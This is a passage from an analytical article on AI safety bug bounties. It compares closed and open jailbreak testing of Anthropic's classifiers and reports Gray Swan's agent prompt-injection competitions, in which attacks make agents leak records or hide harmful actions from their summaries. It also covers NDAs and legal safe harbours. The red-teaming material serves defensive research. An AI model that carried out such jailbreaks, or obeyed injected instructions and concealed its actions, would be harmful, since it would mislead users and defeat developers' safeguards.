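The complaint about funding is probably somewhat weaker now. In August 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups, although these are meant for scientists who use AI in their work rather than for people who test it.

The complaint about independence has held up better. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems, and the schemes that gave some of them credits or computing power. None of the commercial schemes published rules on what researchers could publish or offered long-term access that renewed automatically. For example, Masakhane, an African research community, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages, with free credits from OpenAI. The companies could have ended that access at any time.

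Masakhane still published its results independently, so relying on a company's credits doesn't always lead to censorship. But a team that will need to apply for credits again next year has a reason to avoid annoying the company that awards them, and nobody outside the team would know if it censored itself.

### Whether many testers find more than a few experts

The most direct research on crowd size concerns ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, using the dates and amounts of rewards paid up to February 2016. They found that the number of bugs discovered in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers in it, h, in proportion to h^1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers would therefore find about 2.1 times as many bugs.

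Their explanation is that each researcher has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs that these reveal, and then gets stuck. Within one programme, the frequency with which researchers reached a kth bug fell as k^−1.85, while their total earnings by that point rose as k^1.40. The product of the two is an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45, so a researcher does better by moving to another programme than by continuing with the same one. No single researcher found most of the bugs in any programme.

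Maillart and colleagues conclude that companies should focus on recruiting new testers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to find security staff, because people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest. They also warn that private programmes pay for the selection process and get a smaller pool of testers.

This evidence against vetting is limited. All 35 programmes were public, so the study did not compare a crowd with a hand-picked team. Famous companies, or ones with buggy software, may attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find, which would produce the same pattern. Because the data consist of rewards, they probably leave out researchers who found nothing and the hours that staff spent on bad reports.

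The finding may also apply less well to universal jailbreaks. Ordinary software has many bugs, some of them easy to find, and a crowd can find these one at a time. In a biology bounty, testers are looking for a single jailbreak that is very difficult to find, and a thousand people who each give up after an hour may not find it.

### An invented example

Suppose a new model has one serious flaw. In this invented example, a closed programme has 20 vetted testers, each with a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and an open programme has 500 testers, each with a 0.4% chance. Every tester sends in ten reports, and staff spend 20 minutes on each report.

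If testers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰ for the closed programme and 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ for the open one.

| Invented figures | Closed programme | Open programme |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 20 | 500 |
| Chance that a given tester finds the flaw | 5% | 0.4% |
| Chance that at least one finds it | 64% | 87% |
| Reports to review | 200 | 5,000 |
| Review time | About 67 hours | About 1,667 hours |

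The open programme is more likely to find the flaw, but it needs 25 times as much review time. One person working 40 hours a week could review the closed programme's reports in less than two weeks, but would need about 42 weeks to review the open programme's.

Both percentages depend on the testers' chances being independent, which is unlikely. The vetted testers may have read the same papers and learned the same techniques. If half of all flaws lie outside their shared experience, none of the 20 could find those flaws. If each tester still has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw in the other half, the closed programme's figure falls to 32%, and adding more testers of the same kind could never raise it above 50%.

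Testers in a crowd aren't independent either, because people copy jailbreaks from one another online. In an extreme case, the 500 testers might form 50 groups of ten, with everyone in a group trying the same things. The crowd's chance of finding the flaw would then drop to about 18%, the same as for 50 independent testers. The staff would still have 5,000 reports to read, most of them duplicates.

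A developer that has only 67 hours for review would therefore probably do better to choose 20 people with different backgrounds than the 20 with the strongest records in the same speciality. Someone who works mainly in Kiswahili, or who knows biology but little about AI, might add more than another experienced jailbreaker.

### Designs between open and closed

A developer can keep vetting researchers but have another organisation do it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, government bodies or civil society groups could approve researchers, and that each organisation could take responsibility for any misuse by the people it approves. Meta has tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The proposal would reduce favouritism only if the developer accepted a wide range of partners, including its critics. Longpre and colleagues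 also propose that developers unwilling to give up control publish their selection criteria, set a deadline for answering applicants and give reasons for each decision. These steps would take little effort, and newcomers would at least learn what they lack.

Another approach is to let everyone in and give more access to those who prove themselves. Gray Swan's redesigned Arena, launched in October 2026, works roughly like this. Anyone can try its beginner challenges, which run even when there is no major competition, and earn shareable certificates. The company invites top performers to do paid testing for clients. A newcomer like the Melbourne lawyer can therefore start without a record and build one.

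OpenAI's open security bounty also rewards a good record, but with money rather than access. According to Pogorelec, it pays returning researchers bonuses that rise over five tiers. Maillart and colleagues would presumably be sceptical of these bonuses, since they recommend spending on new recruits instead. OpenAI's plan for separate bonus pools to test newly launched features is closer to their advice, because they found that researchers are drawn to whatever is new.

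Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified security professionals use the company's models for advanced work with fewer interruptions from safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards*. Participants do their own security work rather than look for jailbreaks, but a bounty could use similar tiers and give only the highest one access to unreleased safeguards.

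A qualifying round on harmless tasks would test skill directly instead of relying on a CV. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test environment with nothing secret in it, where applicants try to find flaws and explain how their strategy changed. An AI model could grade the attempts against fixed criteria, so that many entrants wouldn't overwhelm the staff. The task could be as mild as using a single jailbreak to make the children's homework tutor described earlier reveal film endings, swear and write whole essays.

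The harmless task would have to resemble the real one closely enough to be a useful test. But if the tutor used the same safeguards as the developer's main model, a jailbreak that revealed film endings might also unlock something dangerous, so the developer would need to treat the winning entries as sensitive. Passing would show that someone is skilled but not that they are trustworthy, so the developer would still want to know who they were before giving them a model without safeguards.

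## What closed and open testing have found

No developer seems to have had a closed group and the public test the same AI system under the same rules. The closest comparison is between two tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Selected testers attacked a prototype in 2024, and for a week in February 2025 anyone could attack what appears to have been a later version.

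### Anthropic's closed and open tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closed test, for which 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, and 183 of those were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs and a survey that testers spent about 4,720 hours on the task over two months, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400.

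The testers had to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, mostly for partial successes. Even these successes may be overstated, because the most successful testers mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading rather than in the classifiers.

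One report did seem to contain answers to every question, but they came through a software error that let the system keep sending text briefly after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers. But a real attacker could have used the same error, so the count of zero universal jailbreaks doesn't quite apply to the system as a whole.

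In the open test, 13,960 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that the company updated during the challenge. Of these, 339 got past at least one question, and Anthropic estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

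One of the four participants, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic split $55,000 among the four.

It's tempting to conclude that a crowd found in a week what selected testers had missed in two months. But the two tests differed in too many ways to support this:

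| | Closed test (2024) | Open test (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Apparently a later version, built to refuse far fewer harmless requests |
| **Questions** | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| **Feedback** | One retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader throughout |
| **Rewards** | Up to $15,000 per report | None at first; from the third day, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to finish |
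| **Publicity** | Invitation only | Public announcement |

The difference between the systems probably matters most. A classifier that blocks almost half of all ordinary requests is much harder to get past, but nobody could sell it as a product. The crowd also had help from a grader, whereas Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check a weapons recipe only by trying to follow it.

Chance could also explain the results. One of the 339 jailbreakers in the open test found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 active testers in the closed test had the same probability of finding one, the probability that none of them would is (1 − 1/339)¹⁸³, or about 58%.

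### Later versions of the classifiers

Selected testers in Anthropic's bounty programme have since found universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems, again using half the detail of an unguarded model as the standard. The first system had separate classifiers for requests and answers, like the 2024 prototype, but refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in it and estimated that they had spent an average of 27 hours on each.

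| System | Queries from bounty testers | Serious jailbreaks (more than five of eight questions) | Universal jailbreaks (all eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The only universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It therefore did at least as well as the 2024 prototype, which refused almost half of what people asked.

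Serious jailbreaks per query fell by almost three-quarters between the first system and the last, which had one in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half the questions between the first system and the last, and shifted the rewards towards more universal attacks. The classifiers have probably improved, but one jailbreak is too few to estimate the new rate precisely.

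Bounty testers sent the two-stage version more than half a million queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they add that finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Open competitions on AI agents

The largest open tests have concerned AI agents rather than weapons questions. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour that participants targeted. In one case the paper describes, an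 assistant disclosed another patient's medical records.

Many attacks worked on more than one model. Those that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought the rate close to 100% for most models. This was also true of two models that had not been in the competition.

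These figures cover only attacks that had already worked at least once, so a typical attack would do much worse. They still suggest that a developer can't rely on controlling only its own testers to keep a flaw secret, because someone may find the same flaw while testing a competitor's model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with a $40,000 prize pool. This time the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. For example, an assistant asked to check for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

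Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout this competition. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack could count as a new success, and the steady rate may not mean that many flaws were left to find. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. An open competition may therefore be valuable partly because developers can use it to identify people to invite to the next closed one.

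The competition was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They also warn that participants reused attacks that had worked on other models, which may exaggerate how well attacks carry over. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but did not carry over to any of the closed models.

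Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. It ran several rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other companies are co-sponsoring a larger public bounty on prompt injection.

### Government testers with deep access

Unlike an open crowd, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have small teams and unusually good access. OpenAI says its work with them has included testing safeguards against biological misuse and looking for security problems in whole products. The agent takeover that CyberScoop described was one result of this kind of work.

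OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account, covering AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.

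The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model as capable as before, which isn't always the case. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model much less capable.

OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

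The private firms had access similar to AISI's, so access alone doesn't distinguish AISI from them. The system card doesn't give the number of universal jailbreaks the firms found, so they can't be ranked against AISI. It reports that OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

It is unclear whether safeguards are still getting harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, found that the time AISI needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. In 2026, according to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Finding a jailbreak for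 GPT-5.6 Sol again took hours.

The later times are no longer than those at the end of the earlier period, so progress may have stalled, but safeguards could also have improved without the times getting longer. AISI's testers have presumably become more skilled, and safeguards against hacking may be harder to build than safeguards against biological weapons because so many cyber requests are legitimate.

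OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions further internal and external testing but gives no results from government testers.

A refusal rate also can't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. Suppose a developer tries 100 jailbreaks on ten requests each, and the model refuses 91.5% of the time. That could mean 85 jailbreaks worked once each and the rest failed. It could also mean eight worked every time, a ninth worked half the time and the rest failed, which would make the model far more dangerous.

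### Programmes that have found little

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's open safety bounty had rewarded only six reports by June 2026, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The paper dates the start of the bounty to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover either eleven months or three.

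The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. That is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's competitions, where prompt injection worked on every model, including several of OpenAI's. The post also suggests that few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't check.

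OpenAI's bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. In the later Gray Swan competition, no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model. The two figures measure different things, since the competition's failures include every early draft of an attack, but a participant could win money there with an attack too unreliable for OpenAI's bounty. This difference in rules may be reason enough for a skilled tester to choose the competition.

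The results for Claude Fable 5 are more disputed. Anthropic says bounty testers spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 0DIN, a bounty programme that buys jailbreaks from researchers, ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on release day, and eleven succeeded. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator also published a jailbreak of the model shortly before the US government cut off access to it.

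Both accounts can be true, since Hall doesn't say that any of the eleven was universal, or what they unlocked. A jailbreak that works on one mild request would not have qualified for Anthropic's bounty. 0DIN also sells a tool that scans models for such weaknesses, so it has an interest in showing that they exist.

Hall's own comparison is fairly favourable to Anthropic. The same catalogue had produced 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8. The drop to eleven against Fable 5 is probably exaggerated, since 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing its tests, and Hall expects the number to rise.

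### What "no universal jailbreak" means

When testers find no universal jailbreaks, the length of the test puts an upper limit on how often they would be likely to find one. If they find them at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's production classifiers therefore suggest, with 95% confidence, that such testers would find a universal jailbreak less than once every 580 hours, approximately. For the 1,000 hours on Fable 5, the limit is about once every 330 hours.

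The bounty testers needed about 580 hours for each universal jailbreak, whereas AISI's early tests took minutes. That is a substantial improvement in defence, but a popular model has many users. People spent more than 10,000 hours on Anthropic's open demo in one week. If they had all been as skilled as the bounty testers, they would have found about 17 universal jailbreaks at that rate. Most of them were surely less skilled, but a public model stays available for much longer than a week.

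The calculation also depends on attackers being like the testers. The experts who beat the two-stage classifiers had better tools than the bounty testers, and perhaps more patience. Testers could claim Anthropic's 2024 rewards once the answers they obtained had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a better jailbreak. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may also not report it, especially if they could sell it or gain recognition by posting it.

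A test result applies only to the topic and model version tested. Anthropic's bounty results for weapons questions are weak evidence about whether the same model would help with a cyberattack. Readers also need to know the model's refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would pass any test of this kind.

When Anthropic announced its 2024 results, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They cautiously assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. With ten independent steps, an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only about 0.6%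 of the time (0.6¹⁰).

This reply is strongest when the attacker is a novice who depends entirely on the model. Someone with relevant training might need help with only two steps, and would then succeed 36% of the time on the same assumptions. They could also rephrase the question or look up a missing step elsewhere. A developer that publishes only the number of universal jailbreaks leaves out the partial results, which matter most for attackers like these. Anthropic published its partial results in both papers.

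The tests also leave out some of a developer's defences. Anthropic didn't change its classifiers during the open demo, but in normal use it could notice an account that repeatedly triggered them, investigate and update the safeguards. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours of trial and error in a bounty might take much longer for someone who loses their account every few hours, or might never work. No public test has measured how much difference these defences make.

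## Writing the terms: confidentiality, legal protection and pay

Anyone who joins a programme accepts terms on what they may say about their findings, what legal protection they have and how they earn money. The most important clauses are only a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording can matter a lot.

### What a tester may say a year later

Suppose a tester reports a flaw in January, the developer fixes it in March, and she wants to write about it the following January. What she can say depends on the programme she used.

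| Programme | What she may reveal without further permission | What she needs in order to say more |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | That the programme exists and that she took part | Anthropic's express consent |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Nothing about her prompts, the answers, her findings or her correspondence | Presumably OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Nothing about the flaw, including its existence | Anthropic's written confirmation |
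| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme | Nothing until she and Anthropic settle the timing | An agreed date |

In its closed programme, Anthropic forbids researchers to describe the test questions, the classifiers or the models they tested. But Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submitted, indefinitely and without owing them anything more.

OpenAI required an NDA in July 2025 and still required one when it made the programme permanent a year later. The ban on revealing correspondence prevents a researcher from showing anyone whether the company disputed her report or took six months to answer it. OpenAI's announcements include no end date for the NDA and no exception for fixed flaws, though the contract itself may contain them.

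Under the written rules of Anthropic's open security bounty, researchers have no more freedom to publish than under its closed one until the company replies. Unlike in the closed bounty, Anthropic supports publication in principle, but the rules set no date after which researchers may publish without a reply. In an older policy, Anthropic promised to work quickly with researchers towards "timely and safe disclosure", but the bounty's rules omit that promise. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows timelines that it sets in advance and may extend if a patch is unusually hard to deploy.

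### The case for an NDA

Some of what testers see would be dangerous to publish at any time, such as accurate answers about biological weapons. The test questions are sensitive too, because they show which knowledge a company's experts most want to keep from an attacker. If the questions leaked, people could also prepare jailbreaks specifically for them, and the company would have to write new questions.

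Testers sometimes see safeguards before the public does. Anthropic occasionally uses its closed bounty to test classifiers that it hopes to launch, and a tester who described one in a blog post would give attackers a head start.

Early leaks are a danger even when the safeguard is already in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the NDAs' main critics, agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak gets the full score for "discoverability" if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic adds this score to three others, so secrecy makes a jailbreak less severe but not harmless. However, Anthropic wrote the scale for cyber jailbreaks and doesn't ask for an NDA in that programme, so it evidently thinks some reporters will keep a secret without one.

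These are good reasons to keep answers, questions and unreleased safeguards confidential, and everything else until there is a fix. They do much less to justify stopping someone from saying they got past a safeguard last year.

### The case against

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the AI companies' NDAs require silence indefinitely. Under the older norms of coordinated disclosure, a researcher accepted an embargo of a few months and could tell other affected parties privately in the meantime. The NDAs prevent policymakers and the public from finding out how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies fix them. They conclude that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than public safety.

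Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why a researcher would agree to keep quiet, perhaps without pay, "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Moussouris had made a similar complaint about ordinary software. *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) quotes an investigation by the news site CSO in which she and other experts called the platforms' trade in silence a "perversion" of bug reporting. Some NDAs forbade researchers to mention that a private programme existed, and tweeting about one could get them removed from the platform. OpenAI and Anthropic are better in this respect, since both advertise their closed programmes.

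If the company rejects a tester's report, for example because it decides that her jailbreak isn't universal, she may get no money and still can't publish it. The company may well be right, but if it is wrong, she can't ask anyone outside to check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found this complaint in the largely critical reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

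They also suspect that able testers are staying away. One commenter said that the bounty was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". This is weak evidence, because people who are willing to sign have little reason to post about it. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how many accepted applicants refuse to sign.

A theoretical model in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) gives some idea of what is at stake if testers stay away. It covers rules that make it harder or more expensive to take part in a bounty, such as deposits and demands for working demonstrations. These rules burden only honest researchers, since attackers never use the platform. In the paper's main example, a higher entry cost cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the vendor's expected costs, mostly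 from attacks and bounties, rise by about 9%. Fewer reports also mean less work for staff, so the savings can offset this increase when processing is expensive enough. The rules do the most harm to vendors that would lose the most from a breach.

An NDA is plausibly a burden of this kind, although Oyama and colleagues didn't model NDAs. Their numbers come from a calibrated model, not a real programme. Unlike a deposit, an NDA can also prevent leaks.

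### Testing a narrower NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but limit them to harmful outputs and full prompts. A tester could describe her work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

In the homework tutor example, the tester could write that in January she used a single jailbreak to get past the tutor's safeguards on swearing, film spoilers and finished essays, and that the company took nine weeks to fix it. She couldn't publish the prompt or the essays. Parents choosing a tutor would find her account useful, and it would tell attackers little except that such a jailbreak had once existed.

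The proposal does not fully cover unreleased safeguards. A description of a new classifier is neither a prompt nor an output, so the developer would need to add a clause protecting it at least until launch.

A fixed confidentiality period works better for rejected reports than confidentiality that lasts until a fix. A company that sees nothing wrong will never issue a fix, but the tester could still publish when a fixed period ran out. A company that believes a jailbreak is harmless also has little reason to object to a general description of it.

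The same time limit is riskier if the company accepts the report and then can't fix the flaw. Attackers would learn from even a vague account that a working jailbreak exists, and perhaps where to look. The contract would need to allow limited extensions for serious cases.

The phrase "general terms" is also vague enough to cause arguments. The developer could have two weeks to read a draft and object to particular details. If it didn't reply, the tester could publish. This would prevent the indefinite wait possible under Anthropic's security bounty.

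Anthropic's publications suggest that a narrower NDA would be reasonably safe. The company has published how many jailbreaks its selected testers found, roughly how long they took and how many questions each one answered. It therefore doesn't consider such information too dangerous to publish, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether testers may publish it too.

### The legal risks of testing

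Researchers who test without joining a programme have more freedom to speak but less protection. Developers' terms of use usually forbid jailbreaking, and Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms also let companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Losing the account can be serious, since the researcher may need it for all their other work.

In the most detailed example, the image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account after he investigated whether its system was copying existing images. Longpre and colleagues say that suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

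A lawsuit would be much worse. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. A developer could argue that a jailbreaker did this by using a model in a forbidden way. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures controlling access to copyrighted works, and a developer might claim that its safeguards are such measures. It isn't clear that either argument would succeed.

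Most of the documented cases are account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues point to legal threats against software security researchers, but their clearest example involving AI is OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, in which it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Raising that defence is different from suing an independent tester, but the difference might not reassure a cautious tester much.

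A company's promise not to sue also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, as CyberScoop notes. But the department defined that research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so someone testing whether a chatbot will write racist jokes might not be covered.

### Why a security safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks

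Company safe harbours often have the same limitation. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, it is unclear whether the safe harbour in its open security bounty protects someone who finds a jailbreak, because the rules put jailbreaks out of scope but ask people to report them by email.

Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw further than they must to prove that it exists. This rule makes little sense for jailbreaks. While someone who finds a hole in a database can stop after reading one record, a tester can show that a jailbreak is universal only by getting many prohibited answers.

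Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to such wording in 2024 because it gives companies an easy way to obstruct or discourage good-faith research. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a more specific safe harbour for security research. It names both US laws, says it considers research under its policy authorised, and offers a limited exemption from its site's other rules.

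### What happened to the 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. In the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under either law and would waive the terms of use that forbid their work. In the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

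OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though exactly what this covered remained unclear. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the study found that none of the seven developers it examined gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then took the proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not AI safety researchers.

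The most concrete result since then is the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any company can adopt. HackerOne (2026) launched it in January, and its guidance lists the article by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations it follows. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. The company also waives the terms of use that would prevent their research, and will confirm that a researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues them.

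This covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half, because the statement doesn't promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals. The statement also applies only to the adopting company's own systems, so someone whose jailbreak works on three companies' models needs all three to adopt it.

It is hard to tell how many programmes have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, although programmes that adopt the text display a badge. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default but have to opt in to the one for AI, and opting in doesn't bring jailbreaks into a programme's scope. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the fields for both safe harbours are blank in the platform's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules. The blank fields don't mean that Anthropic refused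 either one, but its own wording on good faith conflicts with HackerOne's advice that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter whose signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. Technical retaliation presumably includes banning an account. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But the code is voluntary, and the promise is part of a measure on giving access to evaluators who apply for it, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak by chance may not be able to rely on the promise.

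### Prizes and sliding scales

OpenAI's biology bounties mainly reward the first complete success. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered a fixed second prize to the first team to answer every question using several prompts. OpenAI dropped that prize in April 2026, leaving only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success alongside the main prize.

A prize for the first success caps the company's spending and rewards testers for reporting a complete jailbreak quickly, but it is less effective at bringing in partial ones. A tester who can get the model to answer four of the five questions may do better to work on the fifth before reporting anything, which leaves the flaw unfixed in the meantime. A tester who finishes second may earn nothing and, if she has signed the NDA, can't publish her findings either.

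Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, which gives testers a reason to report partial jailbreaks. In its 2024 test, nobody got the model to answer all ten questions, so a single prize for complete success would have gone unclaimed. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial results. Testing took an estimated 4,720 hours, so the average pay was about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $30 given the uncertainty about the hours. That is poor pay for specialist work, so many testers must have hoped for a large reward or had reasons other than money.

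A sliding scale also gives the company more to decide. Anthropic applies its own rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion", and a tester who thinks she deserved more can't show her jailbreak to anyone else.

### What the company gets for its money

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, used game theory to study how bounties benefit software vendors. In their model, the vendor first decides when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor bugs. Ethical and malicious hackers then choose how hard to search. Only the first hacker to find a severe bug gains anything. The vendor pays a bounty if that hacker is ethical, but suffers a much more expensive breach if the hacker is malicious.

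A larger bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they more often find a vulnerability before malicious hackers do. The vendor trades part of its risk of a very large loss for a smaller, more predictable expense. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that this trade raises the vendor's expected profit whenever a programme is feasible, meaning that the vendor wants to pay a bounty and both kinds of hacker have some chance of finding the vulnerability first.

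The vendor also gains control over publication. Without a programme, an ethical hacker might publish a bug without warning, which costs the vendor some fraction of what a breach would. The model assumes that everyone in the programme follows its disclosure rules, which removes this cost. But in the model the bounty raises profit even if this cost was already zero, so a company doesn't need to pay for secrecy to make a bounty worthwhile. The paper recommends time limits on secrecy, with a few details released before the patch and fuller ones afterwards.

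The most profitable bounty for a severe bug is

p = ½[T + (c_w/c_b)W − r] − ½ · c_w(m + n)(m + n − 1)/(mK)

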